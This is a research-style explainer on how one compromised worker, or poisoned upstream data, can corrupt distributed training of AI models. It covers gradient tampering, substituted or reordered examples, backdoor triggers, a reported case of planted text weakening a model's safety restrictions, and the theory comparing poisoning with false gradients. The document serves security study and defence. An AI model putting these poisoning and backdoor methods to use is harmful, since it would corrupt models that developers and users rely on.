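# Gradient tampering and data poisoning by a single worker in a distributed training run

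## How thousands of workers train one model

Distributed training is the standard way to build a large AI model because no single chip has enough memory or speed. Many machines share the computation, each processing a different part of the training data, and they merge their results at every step of a run that can last for weeks. The finished model therefore depends on thousands of machines, any of which could be faulty or under someone else's control. A corrupted machine could send a false result, or correctly compute a result from corrupted examples, and either would affect the merged model. How much one machine can influence the model in these ways depends on how the results are merged.

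### One training step

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turn a piece of text into a prediction of what comes next. Training starts from useless values and improves them in small steps. In each step the training program takes a batch of examples, runs the model on them and computes the loss, a single number that is high when the predictions were bad. It then computes the gradient, which gives, for every parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. An optimizer, meaning the rule that turns a gradient into new weights, then moves every parameter a little way in the direction that lowers the loss. The simplest such rule is

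θ_new = θ_old − η · g

where θ stands for all the parameters, g for the gradient (a list of the same length) and η for the learning rate, a small number that the engineers choose.

Once the weights, the code and any random choices are fixed, the examples determine the gradient, apart from small rounding differences. So whoever picks the examples can influence how the weights change without altering any code.

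Current training runs use very large batches. The larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese family of language models, was trained on 33 trillion tokens (word fragments) in batches of up to 94.4 million tokens, which takes at least about 350,000 steps.

### Splitting the batch between workers

The usual way to share out a batch is data parallelism. Each of N workers holds the same weights and receives its own slice of the batch. Worker number i computes a gradient g_i on its slice, and the system averages the results:

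g = (1/N) Σ g_i

If the slices are equal in size, this average is the gradient that one machine would have computed on the whole batch. Every worker then applies the same update to its copy of the weights, so all copies remain identical at each step. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe this as a basic premise of training in today's clusters. Whatever a bad worker adds to the average therefore goes into every copy, and all the other workers compute their next gradients from the altered weights.

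Suppose 1,000 workers each compute the gradient for a single parameter. For 999 of them it is 0.10, and for the last, which happened to draw unusual examples, it is 0.30. The average is (999 × 0.10 + 0.30) / 1,000 = 0.1002. The last worker has moved the result by 0.0002, a thousandth of the 0.20 by which it differs from the rest. Each worker's gradient has a weight of one thousandth in the average, so anything unusual about it normally has little effect.

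Each worker's weight in a plain average is fixed, but the value it can report has no limit. Had the last worker reported 100.1 instead of 0.30, the average would have doubled to 0.20. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, had to account for this because they trained a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet with unvetted participants. They scaled the contributions relative to the median size before averaging, so that no participant could dominate through size alone.

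Clusters average gradients with an all-reduce, a network operation that adds them together and gives every machine the result. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (Fan, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA training system whose network switches can do part of the adding. Only the sum remains after the step unless the operator saves the individual gradients, so there is ordinarily no record of what each worker sent.

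A "worker" here is one machine, or one group of chips, that computes gradients on its share of the data. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on governance, defines the unit of data parallelism as typically a GPU (the kind of chip that does most AI computation) or a group of GPUs. In the largest run that Fan and colleagues report, 12,288 GPUs trained a model of two trillion parameters, and each GPU processed one text sequence per step. The model was too big for one chip, so they split its dense weights (the ones that every token passes through) across groups of 64 GPUs, which made 192 copies of those weights. Each GPU therefore supplied one of the 12,288 sequences in a step, and each group supplied 1/192 of them.

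*Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) presents Meta's software for linking more than 100,000 GPUs. Hardware failures are routine at such sizes. Avraham and colleagues cite Meta's training of Llama 3 405B on 16,384 GPUs, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, mostly from faults in GPUs or memory. A crash is easy to notice because the training step cannot finish without the missing machine, but a wrong number does not delay the step.

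### From the average to the new weights

Two further operations stand between the averaged gradient and the weights, and both limit how far a single step can go.

Gradient clipping caps the length, or norm, of the gradient. The norm ‖g‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If it exceeds a threshold c, the program multiplies the whole gradient by c/‖g‖. With a threshold of 1 and a norm of 4, every entry shrinks to a quarter of its value, and the direction stays the same. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (2012) proposed clipping as a cure for sudden jumps in the gradient, and *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) calls it almost standard for large language models. But *ZClip* (2025) found that spikes persisted in a one-billion-parameter model trained with a fixed threshold of 1.0, because the typical norm drifts during training.

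The more important limitation here is that clipping happens after the workers' contributions are averaged. The system of Fan and colleagues clips this way, using one global norm for the whole gradient. If one oversized contribution has skewed the average, clipping shrinks the honest and bad parts by the same factor. This keeps the run from diverging but leaves the bad part's share of the update unchanged.

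The optimizer limits the step in another way. Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced and which is still in wide use in variants such as AdamW, keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square:

m_t = β₁ · m_(t−1) + (1 − β₁) · g_t

v_t = β₂ · v_(t−1) + (1 − β₂) · g_t²

The parameter then moves by α · m_t / √v_t, where α is the step size the engineers set. This leaves out a correction for the first steps and a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The division cancels the overall scale of the gradients. If every gradient were ten times larger, m_t and √v_t would both grow tenfold and the step would be the same. Kingma and Ba show that each parameter's movement per step stays roughly within α, except when its gradient has been zero at every earlier step. With their suggested settings (β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999), such a parameter's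 first movement can reach α · 0.1/√0.001, or about 3.2 times α.

With the same settings, the gradient of any one step enters the running average m_t with a weight of 0.1, which falls to about 0.035 ten steps later. A single bad step therefore affects the running average only briefly, but the change it makes to the model's weights remains until later training happens to undo it.

Some newer recipes fix the size of each step more firmly. *DeepSeek-V4* uses AdamW for a few components and an optimizer called Muon for most parameters. Muon computes the update for a whole matrix of weights at once, and the DeepSeek team then rescales each update matrix to a set magnitude. The gradient therefore affects the direction in which the weight matrix moves but has little effect on how far it moves.

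A malicious worker therefore cannot count on doing harm through one very large step, but it can still influence the direction of each step it takes part in.

### Whose data a worker holds

A worker's shard is the part of the training data that it processes. Who chooses the data in a shard varies with the kind of training, and much of the argument about poisoned data depends on this.

In a laboratory's own cluster, the laboratory decides which data each worker trains on. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (Wang, Charles and colleagues, 2021) describes the conventional arrangement, in which a single curator partitions the data and distributes it among the workers. The data sits in a central store, the curator can shuffle and redistribute it at will, and any worker can read any part of it. "The worker's own data" therefore loosely means the slice that the training plan assigned to it.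 The worker's declared data is that slice, including the order of the examples. If a worker trains on anything else, it has departed from the plan, and the operator has the original slice to compare against.

In federated learning, by contrast, each worker trains on its own data. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) defines it as a setting in which many clients train a model together under a central server while each keeps its raw data private. In Google's phone keyboard, a well-known example, each phone computes updates from what its user types, and the typed text never leaves the phone. The server has no list of the examples a worker should have used, and the design doesn't allow it to inspect the ones the worker did use.

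In open training over the internet, as in federated learning, strangers own the machines. Participants could also bring their own data, but in two of the largest recent runs the data was supplied to them. In the run that *Covenant-72B* describes, the organizers prepared the text, put it in online storage and assigned each participant a portion to download. They also tested whether participants had used their assigned text. Lidin and colleagues explain that a validator program measured how much a contribution improved the model on the participant's assigned data and on other data, and gave a negative score if the improvement was greater on the other data. Avraham and colleagues describe a run in which 330 contributed machines helped to train an 8.6-billion-parameter model on a public dataset over 40 days. Separate "trainer" processes drew batches from a dataset shard and passed them to the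 machines with GPUs. Both runs used data specified in advance, as training on a laboratory's cluster does, but their organizers did not control the hardware that processed it.

The distinction also affects how to read the research. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, observes in its survey of machine learning attacks that those made through a participant's model updates are most prevalent in federated learning. Results from that setting often assume that a client may hold any data it likes. A worker in a cluster is assigned its slice of data from a central store, so it has less freedom, at least in principle.

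### Two kinds of damage

An availability attack makes the whole model useless by degrading it on all inputs alike. NIST notes that ordinary performance measures usually reveal this. A laboratory that watches its loss curve will probably lose some time and have to return to an earlier saved copy of the weights.

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is in the input. NIST gives BadNets, from 2017, as the earliest example. BadNets added a small patch to some of the training images and relabelled those images as a chosen class. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to that class. In a language model, the trigger would be something in the text. To use a backdoor, an attacker has to influence training to plant it and then get the trigger into an input after the model is released.

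A successful backdoor barely changes the model's behaviour on inputs without the trigger, so a test set that lacks the trigger won't reveal it. A backdoor is therefore a more serious threat from a single worker than an attack that ruins the model, because a backdoored model can pass its tests and go into use, while a ruined one is never released.

### Three tools for checking

Most proposals for catching a corrupted worker rely on a few standard devices from computer security.

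A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing even one character of the file changes the fingerprint, so a signed list of hashes, called a data manifest, can specify exactly which examples belong to the declared data.

A trusted execution environment is hardware that isolates a program and its data from the rest of the machine. It is meant to prevent even the machine's administrator from reading or altering them.

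Attestation is a statement, signed by the hardware, of which program is running in which environment. A remote party can check the signature before accepting the program's output, but attesting the program does not by itself verify the examples it was given.

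## Where gradient tampering ends and shard poisoning begins

Researchers divide attacks by a training participant in several ways. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, give a division that comes close to what a distributed run needs. Their setting is a form of federated learning in which each participant fits a local model to its own data and also helps to train a shared one. At every step the participant reports a gradient that pulls the shared model towards its local model. A dishonest participant can interfere at three points:

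- In data poisoning, it fabricates a dataset and then performs every other operation as expected.
- In a model attack, it puts a model of its own choosing in place of the fitted local model and computes the gradient from that.
- In a gradient attack, it sends any gradient it likes at each step, as long as the gradient is plausible. The server ignores vectors that no local model could have produced.

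In ordinary data parallelism, every worker holds the same weights, so there is no local model to replace. A worker that computes its gradient from other weights sends a false gradient, which makes the model attack a kind of gradient attack. Data poisoning covers two cases, because a worker in a cluster receives its examples from someone else. Either the worker changed the examples, or they were already bad when they arrived.

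Other common terms are too coarse for this. NIST distinguishes data poisoning, in which an adversary inserts or modifies training samples, from model poisoning, in which the adversary controls the model and its parameters. Work on fault tolerance uses the term Byzantine worker, which covers both. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) allows such a worker to send any vector. *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019) includes software bugs, hardware defects, hacked machines and machines that hold maliciously labelled data under the term. The broad term suits mathematical proofs, since a system that tolerates any vector tolerates all of these, but it is less useful for deciding which check would have caught the problem.

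### Three questions about a gradient

Blanchard and colleagues remark in passing that workers who receive a proposed update cannot tell whether its sender computed it correctly on real data. That remark contains two separate conditions, one about the computation and one about the data. The second condition divides again when a training plan specifies the data in advance, which gives three questions to ask of any contribution:

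1. Computation: is the gradient what the declared code gives on the examples the worker used?
2. Assignment: are those examples the declared data?
3. Content: is the declared data harmless?

Let G(θ, B) be the gradient that the declared code computes from the current weights θ and a set of examples B. Let D be the data that the plan assigns to the worker for this step, and let ĝ be the vector the worker sends. An honest worker sends ĝ = G(θ, D), apart from rounding.

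In gradient tampering, ĝ differs from G(θ, B), where B is the data the worker actually used, so the contribution fails on computation. In shard poisoning, ĝ equals G(θ, B), but B differs from D because someone has replaced or altered the examples. The contribution passes on computation but fails on assignment. In upstream poisoning, ĝ equals G(θ, D), but the poison is part of D, so the contribution fails only on content.

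These definitions depend on what happened inside the machine, which may be impossible to determine from the vector alone. A made-up gradient could equal the correct gradient of some other set of examples, and the equivalence theorem of Farhadkhani and colleagues concerns when poisoned data can have the same effect as a false gradient. An operator who holds D can still compute G(θ, D) and compare it with ĝ. This check detects both tampering and substitution but can't distinguish between them, and it misses upstream poisoning, which produces no mismatch.

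In federated learning, no plan specifies D, so the question about assignment has no answer. The server cannot distinguish a phone that trains on fabricated text from one whose owner typed that same text.

### Examples that change after the check

Suppose a worker reads its slice from storage, computes the hash, finds that it matches the data manifest and loads the text into memory. Malicious software then rewrites a few passages before the training code uses them. The worker computes the correct gradient for the rewritten text, but that is not the text it was assigned. The hash check was genuine, but it only established what the file contained when the worker read it.

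Such a change could happen in many places. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) list several for their data-ordering attack: the operating system that handles file requests, the disk, the storage manager, the software that draws random samples, and the code that fetches batches ahead of time. They add that different parties may control these components in large training systems.

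This case also shows that the border between data and code has to be set by convention. Someone who modifies the tokenizer has changed code, but the effect is that the model receives different examples. The natural place for the border is the point where tokens enter the model. Altering the input before that point is a problem of assignment, and anything that goes wrong after it is a problem of computation. A modified tokenizer or data loader therefore counts as substitution, even though installing one may require the same control of the machine as falsifying the gradient.

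### Honest examples in a manipulated order

Shumailov and colleagues raise a harder case, in which every example is genuine and every gradient is correct, but an attacker has chosen the order of the examples.

Order makes no difference within a batch, because the gradient of a batch is an average. It matters between batches because each step moves the weights, and the next gradient is computed at the new position. Take two batches, A and B, with gradients g_A and g_B at the starting weights θ, and let H_A and H_B be the matrices of second derivatives, which describe how each gradient changes as the weights move. To second order in the learning rate η, training on A and then B gives

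θ − η(g_A + g_B) + η² · H_B · g_A

Reversing the order leaves the main part of the update unchanged. It changes only the last term, which is multiplied by η² and now contains H_A · g_B.

For example, suppose a single parameter starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1. The gradient on batch A is θ − 1, and the gradient on batch B is 3θ + 1. Training on A first moves the parameter to 0.1, where the gradient on B is 1.3, so the parameter ends at −0.03. Training on B first moves it to −0.1, where the gradient on A is −1.1, so it ends at 0.01. The order of the batches therefore slightly changes the resulting model. Under random shuffling, such differences mostly cancel over many steps, but an attacker can try to make them add up.

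The measured effects of reordering training data vary a lot. When Shumailov and colleagues changed only the order of whole batches, an image classifier's test accuracy fell from about 91% to between 78% and 80%, but a news article classifier was practically unaffected. Rearranging individual examples, so that different ones shared a batch, reduced the image classifiers to roughly random guessing for most of training. *Let the Neurons Die* (2026) reports that putting 20 to 100 selected examples, out of 60,000, at the start lowered accuracy modestly, and the model still trained.

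LeDoux (2026) reports the largest contrast in *The Order Is The Message*, after training small models on the same arithmetic examples in different orders. With two fixed orders, models reached 99.5% accuracy on unseen problems within 487 and 659 passes through the data. With fresh shuffling on every pass, accuracy was 0.30% after 5,000 passes, and one deliberately unhelpful order prevented learning. LeDoux points out that an audit of the examples would find nothing wrong. But the successful orders were applied over hundreds of passes through one small dataset, which is very different from training a language model on trillions of tokens.

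Shumailov and colleagues also planted a backdoor in an image classifier using only genuine images. On average, 91% of triggered test images received the attacker's label when the attacker could read the model, and 68% did when it could not. With ordinary poisoned images, the rate was over 99%. With a different trigger, the genuine-image attack was much less successful, at 22–34% with access to the model and 16–18% without, where chance is about 10%. Some examples could appear repeatedly and others not at all, so the attacker changed which examples the model saw as well as when it saw them.

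In all of these experiments, one party set the sequence for the whole run. In a run with a thousand workers, each can rearrange only its own thousandth of each batch, so the results are little guide to what one worker could achieve alone. They are more relevant to someone who controls the shared data pipeline.

How to classify a manipulated order depends on what the training plan fixed. If the plan states the order, a worker that departs from it fails on assignment. If the plan only lists the examples and leaves the order to a random number generator, someone can manipulate the generator while leaving every listed example in place, and the assignment check will still pass. NIST names the random number generator among the source code that an attacker might modify, and Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers must be able to show where the randomness behind their batches came from.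 If the plan's author deliberately chose a harmful order, an honest worker will follow it, and the contribution will fail only on content.

This is why the order counts as part of the declared data. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) derives the order from the dataset, so changing one bit of one example produces a completely different sequence.

### Poison that arrives in an honest worker's shard

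Suppose someone publishes poisoned pages on the web, a crawler collects them, and the training plan happens to assign them to one worker's shard. This is upstream poisoning, because the worker used the examples it received and computed the correct gradient from them. Any other worker with the same shard would have sent the same gradient, so replacing the machine would not change the result.

The classification is less clear when the plan identifies data loosely. In *Can Open Be Too Open?*, Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) note that some developers release their training data as a list of web addresses, and that whoever controls those pages can change them later. If the plan also records a hash of each page, a changed page no longer matches, and a worker that trains on it fails on assignment. If the plan records only the addresses, both the old and the new page match it, so the change counts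 as upstream poisoning.

### Wrong gradients without an attacker

A faulty chip can also send a wrong gradient. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes silent data corruption, in which a hardware fault produces an incorrect result without raising any error, and the training software uses the result as if it were valid. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) attributes most such cases in large runs to hidden hardware defects that appear only under certain conditions or after long stress.

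The gradient from such a chip differs from what the declared code would produce, so it fails on computation just as a malicious worker's does. "Tampering" is the wrong word, since nobody tampered, but a check that compares ĝ with the correct value works the same way whatever the cause of the difference. Intent does affect what to expect next, because a malicious worker can push in the same direction at every step, while a defect has no goal.

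Failures on the other two questions can also be innocent. A bug in a data loader could feed a worker the wrong slice. Wang and colleagues observe that data poisoning can occur without an adversary, because noisy data collection can produce harmful outliers even when every participant trains honestly.

Some participants never handle training text. Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) showed in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* that a participant who controls only a middle group of the model's layers, and none of the data, can still plant a backdoor by departing from the declared computation.

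### What access each route needs

To tamper with gradients, an attacker has to control what runs on the worker during training, which could be the training program, a library it loads, or the system underneath. The attacker needs this control at every step they want to influence.

An attacker who controls a worker can also substitute its training examples, and in a cluster, substitution would often happen this way. However, an attacker who can only write to the stored data can change the worker's shard but cannot make the worker send anything other than the correct gradient of the data it reads.

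When an attacker has write access to storage, the category of the attack depends on when they edit the file. If they edit it after the operator has signed the data manifest, the file no longer matches its hash, and a worker that trains on it fails the assignment check. If they make the same edit before the signing, the manifest records the poisoned version as correct. An integrity check can therefore detect only the later edit, even though both require the same permission.

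The least demanding route is to publish text and wait. Zingg and colleagues say this attacker controls only a small fraction of the training data and doesn't know whether or when anyone will collect it. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a policy report on backdoors, add that the attacker cannot control whether the text survives filtering or has the intended effect. They cite a real case from 2025, when a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that later went into the training of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. Users could then get around the model's safety restrictions.

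Publishing poisoned data is much less useful against the later stages of training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Banerjee and Aarne say that most of the data for these stages comes from private sources, so poisoning it generally takes an insider. They expect insiders to succeed more often, though they haven't measured this, because insiders can study the data filters and companies probably vet this data less strictly. But insiders also face obstacles that outsiders don't, which Zingg and colleagues list as code review, data audits, access restrictions and evaluations before release.

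### Three meanings of "easier"

Authors often call data poisoning the easier attack, which can mean that it needs less access, needs less skill or is less likely to be noticed. An attack can have one of these advantages without having all three.

The claim about access holds for upstream poisoning, since anyone can publish text, but not for substitution inside a cluster worker. An attacker who rewrites examples in the worker's memory needs access to the machine or to the data path leading to it, and an attacker with access to the machine could often alter the gradient as well.

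*Threats to Federated Learning* (Lyu, Yu and Yang, 2020) says that any participant can poison data, while model poisoning takes sophisticated technical ability and a lot of computing power. Wang and colleagues agree that data poisoning is generally easier, because the attacker only has to influence how a participant collects data and can leave the training software alone. Both comparisons come from federated learning, where participants own their data and can edit it freely. In a cluster, the attacker has to break into something before changing either the data or the gradient, which removes much of the difference in difficulty. The skill required also depends on the attacker's aim. Sending random numbers takes almost none, and Lyu and colleagues rate attacks with a specific target as harder than attacks that only lower accuracy.

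Farhadkhani and colleagues argue that gradient attacks are intuitively the most harmful, because the attacker can adapt each gradient to what happens during training, but that this also makes the attacks more likely to look suspicious. Someone who poisons data can hand over the whole dataset, prove that the computation was honest and insist that the data is sincere.

That defence depends on there being no declared data. A cluster worker that substituted its examples could prove that its arithmetic was right, but handing over the examples would show that they were not the ones it had been assigned. Upstream poisoners still have an advantage because their text is in the official dataset, every worker that processes it behaves correctly, and even if someone finds the poison, it may be hard to say who put it there. Zingg and colleagues make this point about dishonest developers, who can always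 reply that someone else poisoned the data before they collected it.

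## Whether poisoned examples can reproduce any false gradient

An attacker who can send any gradient can affect the model at least as much as one who can only change the examples. To get the effect of a poisoned dataset, a tampering worker can simply run the declared code on that dataset and send the result. In symbols, let A(θ) be the set of gradients that some collection of examples would produce at the current weights θ:

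A(θ) = { G(θ, B) : B is any collection of allowed examples }

A worker that tampers with its gradient can send any vector of d numbers, where d is the number of parameters, but a worker that substitutes examples can send only those in the smaller set A(θ).

It is harder to settle whether an attacker who controls only examples can achieve everything that false gradients can. The answer affects how much a defence gains by making workers prove that they computed their gradients correctly. If examples could reproduce every false gradient, a worker that computed correctly on data it chose would be as dangerous as one that made up its gradients.

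### The equivalence theorem

Farhadkhani and colleagues proved a form of the converse in 2022, for their federated setting with local models and a shared one. Call the shared model ρ, and let participant n have the dataset D_n and the local model θ_n. Training looks for the models that minimize

Σ L_n(θ_n, D_n) + Σ R(ρ, θ_n)

The loss L_n is high when participant n's local model fits that participant's data badly. The penalty R, or regularizer, is high when a local model is far from the shared model ρ. At each step, participant n reports the gradient of its penalty with respect to ρ, and the server moves ρ in the direction opposite to the sum of the reported gradients.

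The theorem has five assumptions:

- Every loss L_n is convex, meaning that its graph curves upward like a bowl. A convex loss has no false bottoms where training could get stuck.
- The penalty is λ‖ρ − θ_n‖², λ‖ρ − θ_n‖ or λ√(1 + ‖ρ − θ_n‖²), where λ sets its strength.
- The learning rate is constant.
- The gradient attack converges, which means that the vectors the attacker sends settle down to a limit.
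- The system has a property called local PAC* learning. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", and the asterisk indicates that the definition ignores computing cost. Suppose a participant has a preferred model and supplies examples labelled by that model, perhaps with some noise. With enough of these examples, training will bring the participant's local model as close as desired to the preferred one, with a probability as near to 1 as desired, whatever data the others supply.

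Now fix the data of everyone except the attacker, participant s, and choose any target model θ†. Under these assumptions, a converging gradient attack that brings ρ to θ† exists if and only if, for every ε > 0, there is a dataset D_s for which

‖ρ* − θ†‖ ≤ ε

where ρ* is the shared model that results from training on D_s together with everyone else's data. In words, if an attacker can steer the shared model to some target with false gradients, the attacker can also get as close as they like to that target with examples alone.

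The theorem compares final models. It implies that some dataset leads training to nearly the same final model as the false gradients do, but not that every false gradient along the way has a set of examples that reproduces it.

### From a false gradient to a dataset

The proof goes through the model attack, in which the attacker holds its local model at a chosen value.

In a successful gradient attack, the attacker's vectors converge to some limit g and the shared model converges to θ†. The model stops moving only when the reported gradients sum to zero, so g must cancel the sum of the honest participants' gradients at θ†. For each of the three penalties, some local model produces the gradient g, or one arbitrarily close to it. An attacker who holds its local model at that value will bring the shared model close to θ†. This step needs convexity, which guarantees that a point where the gradients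 cancel minimizes the loss.

The attacker then replaces the chosen local model with data by using that model to label a large number of examples. By local PAC* learning, training on these examples recovers a local model very close to the chosen one. Farhadkhani and colleagues use a continuity argument to show that the remaining error has only a small effect on the shared model.

The other direction of the theorem is easier to prove. Any poisoned dataset leaves the attacker with some local model after training. If the attacker had fixed its local model at that value from the start, the shared model would have had the same minimum. The honest gradients from a fixed model are a converging gradient attack when the learning rate is small enough.

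Suppose ten participants train a one-parameter model using the squared penalty with λ = 1. Nine of them have so much data that their local models stay at 1. With this penalty the shared model is the average of the ten local models, so it would also be 1 if the tenth participant were honest. The tenth participant is an attacker who wants it to be 2. At ρ = 2 each honest participant reports 2 × (2 − 1) = 2, for a total of 18, so the attacker has to send −18 to cancel it. A local model of 11 produces this gradient, since 2 × (2 − 11) = −18, and the average of nine 1s and one 11 is 2.

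The attacker now needs examples that bring its local model to 11 in training. Suppose each example is a measurement of 11, with loss ½(θ − 11)². The shared model ends at about 1.36 with one such example, 1.85 with ten and 1.98 with a hundred. It never quite reaches 2 because the penalty always pulls the attacker's local model slightly towards the shared one. The theorem allows an error of ε for this reason.

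### How much data the attacker needs

The theorem guarantees that a suitable dataset exists but doesn't limit its size. For linear regression with the squared penalty, Farhadkhani and colleagues show that a single example is enough, but the size of its input grows in proportion to the number of participants N, and its label grows with N², so basic outlier detection could flag it. An attacker who keeps the inputs to an ordinary size needs a number of examples that grows with N². For classification, Farhadkhani and colleagues warn that labelling random inputs may take too many examples, although they found a method that needs fewer and worked on images of handwritten digits.

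A worker in a cluster cannot add data in this way, because it processes a fixed number of examples per step and has no local model that extra examples could hold in place. Farhadkhani and colleagues note that their framework approaches ordinary training with a single shared model as λ grows very large, but the attack still needs more data. The theorem therefore doesn't directly establish what one worker with a fixed share of the batch could do, even for a convex model.

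The requirement of local PAC* learning is the more serious obstacle for large AI models. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that linear and logistic regression have this property and explain why their argument fails for deep networks. Swapping two neurons in a network, along with their connections, changes the network's list of parameters but not its behaviour. Many different parameter lists therefore fit the same data equally well, and no amount of data can identify the "preferred" one.

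They make an exception for training only the last layer of a network while the earlier layers stay fixed, because the last layer by itself is a linear model. But the attacker would then have to find inputs that the fixed layers turn into the internal vectors the attack needs. They suggest that generative networks could sometimes supply such inputs.

### What follows if the two attacks are equivalent

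In *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022) use the theorem in a much broader argument, claiming that no large model trained on varied, unverified user data can be both highly accurate and secure. Training averages vectors from many users, and mathematicians have proved limits on how well any method can estimate an average when some of the vectors are malicious. Those limits assume that an attacker can submit any vector. A company that collects data and trains centrally could object that the limits don't apply to it because its users submit only examples.

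The equivalence theorem answers this objection. If poisoned data can do as much harm as false gradients, the limits on defending against false gradients also apply to poisoning, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues conclude that securing training against poisoning is as hard as securing the aggregation of gradients. For example, no algorithm can guarantee a good shared model once half of the participants poison their data.

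The result carries the condition "at least under their setting", which matters a great deal for large models because the setting is convex and needs local PAC* learning, a property deep networks generally lack. For a language model, the conclusion is therefore an unproven analogy with simpler models. For every kind of model, a defence that withstands any gradient a worker might send also withstands any examples the worker might use. It does not follow that a defence against poisoned examples has to be equally strong.

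Later theoretical results on robust aggregation, which replaces the plain average with a rule that limits outliers, are mixed. *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) shows that for a class of smooth losses, including some non-convex ones, the best achievable guarantees against arbitrary gradients, the stronger attack, are also optimal against poisoned data, up to constant factors.

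That result concerns how well training minimizes the loss. In *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025) studied instead how well a model does on data it was not trained on. For convex losses and one leading aggregation rule, they proved that false gradients can cause strictly larger errors on unseen data than any poisoned examples can when at least a third of the workers are corrupt. The gap widens as the corrupt share approaches half. They have no such proof for smaller shares, but false gradients also did more damage there in simulations with 15 workers. They add that the 2022 equivalence covers only plain averaging.

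Boudou and colleagues attribute the difference to two restrictions on the poisoner. A poisoned gradient must be the gradient of the loss function on some example, so it cannot be an arbitrary vector. The poisoner must also choose its dataset before training begins, whereas a tampering worker can react to what it observes.

### Which gradients examples can produce

The restriction to real gradients is tighter for some models than for others. In linear regression, it disappears if inputs and labels can take any value. The loss on an example with input x and label y is ½(w·x − y)², where w stands for the weights, and its gradient is (w·x − y)x. Every vector is then the gradient on some example, so A(θ) contains all vectors.

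Logistic regression, the standard linear method for sorting inputs into two classes, is different. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, show that every gradient g that data can produce there satisfies

w·g ≥ −0.28 (approximately)

Training moves the weights in the direction of −g, so this inequality limits how quickly data can push the weights further in the direction they already point. The limit exists because an example the model already classifies correctly and confidently has almost no gradient. No dataset can produce a gradient that violates the inequality, but a tampering worker can send a vector that violates it by any amount.

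Logistic regression is also one of the models to which the equivalence theorem applies. There is no contradiction, because the theorem concerns where training ends and allows unlimited data. Lu and colleagues calculated how much data is necessary. For a target model w, let g_clean be the average gradient of the clean data at w. Training can come to rest at w only if the poisoned examples, counted as a fraction of the clean ones, amount to at least

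τ = max(w·g_clean / 0.28, 0)

Below this threshold, no poisoned set will work. Lu and colleagues directly overwrote the weights of a linear classifier for handwritten digits, which cut its accuracy from 92% to 21%. They then estimated that reproducing those weights through data would take 1.15 poisoned examples for every clean one. With that many poisoned examples, their attack brought accuracy to within about one percentage point of 21%.

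For neural networks, crossing the corresponding threshold is necessary but does not guarantee that data can reach the target. Nobody has a full description of A(θ) for a deep network, but simple counting suggests that it is much smaller than the space of all vectors. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, so varying one image can vary the gradient in at most 3,072 independent ways, and even a modest network has many more parameters than that. Text is more restrictive in one respect. Because it consists of discrete tokens, there are only finitely many texts of a given length, and they can produce only finitely many gradients, although some of these may come close to a desired vector.

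The structure of a language model's layers further limits which gradients poisoned text can produce. The gradient of a weight matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices, one per token, each built from a single input vector. A short text therefore gives a gradient of low rank, meaning that it varies in only a few independent directions. Petrov and colleagues (2024) used this fact in *DAGER* to recover private text from gradients. They showed that when a batch has fewer tokens than the layer's width, the gradient of certain attention weights spans exactly the same directions as the layer's inputs. A false gradient need not have low rank, so a short poisoned text cannot reproduce every false gradient.

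The rank limit weakens as the amount of text grows. *SOMP* (2026), another paper on recovering text from gradients, notes that the attention gradient approaches full rank with many inputs or long sequences. Rank may therefore do little to restrict a worker that processes thousands of tokens per step, but full rank does not mean that the worker can produce any gradient it chooses.

### A direct test on image classifiers

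An attacker may not need to be able to produce every gradient, since those that poisoned data can produce might be harmful enough. Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) tested this in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, using small neural networks that classified images from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with ten classes.

Comparisons between the two kinds of attack usually favour false gradients, because the attacker can choose a new one at every step, while a poisoner fixes the data in advance. Bouaziz and colleagues removed this difference by letting both attackers see the current weights and change their contribution at every step. Neither attacker saw the honest examples in the batch, but both had separate images from the same source. One attacker sent three kinds of false gradient from earlier research. The other searched for images whose true gradients were as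 close as possible to those false ones. The researchers varied the attacker's share of each batch from 1% to 48% and ran every setting four times.

At a share of 1%, all three kinds of false gradient limited the best validation accuracy to about 10%, the same as random guessing with ten classes. This happened under both SGD (stochastic gradient descent, the simple update rule) and Adam, so Adam's division by the recent size of the gradients gave no protection.

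The poisoned images were less reliable. Under SGD, with a 1% share of poisoned images, one of the three attacks made training break down (diverge) in three of the four runs. The other two attacks slowed training slightly at most. The three failed runs still matter because Bouaziz and colleagues were the first to make a neural network useless with a small minority of poisoned examples.

Under Adam, the poisoned images only slowed training. Without poison, the network reached its best validation accuracy, 67.1%, after four passes through the data. With 1% poison, it reached 66.3% to 66.4% after five or six passes. When a fifth of each batch was poison, it still reached 61% to 63%, but needed 17 to 34 passes.

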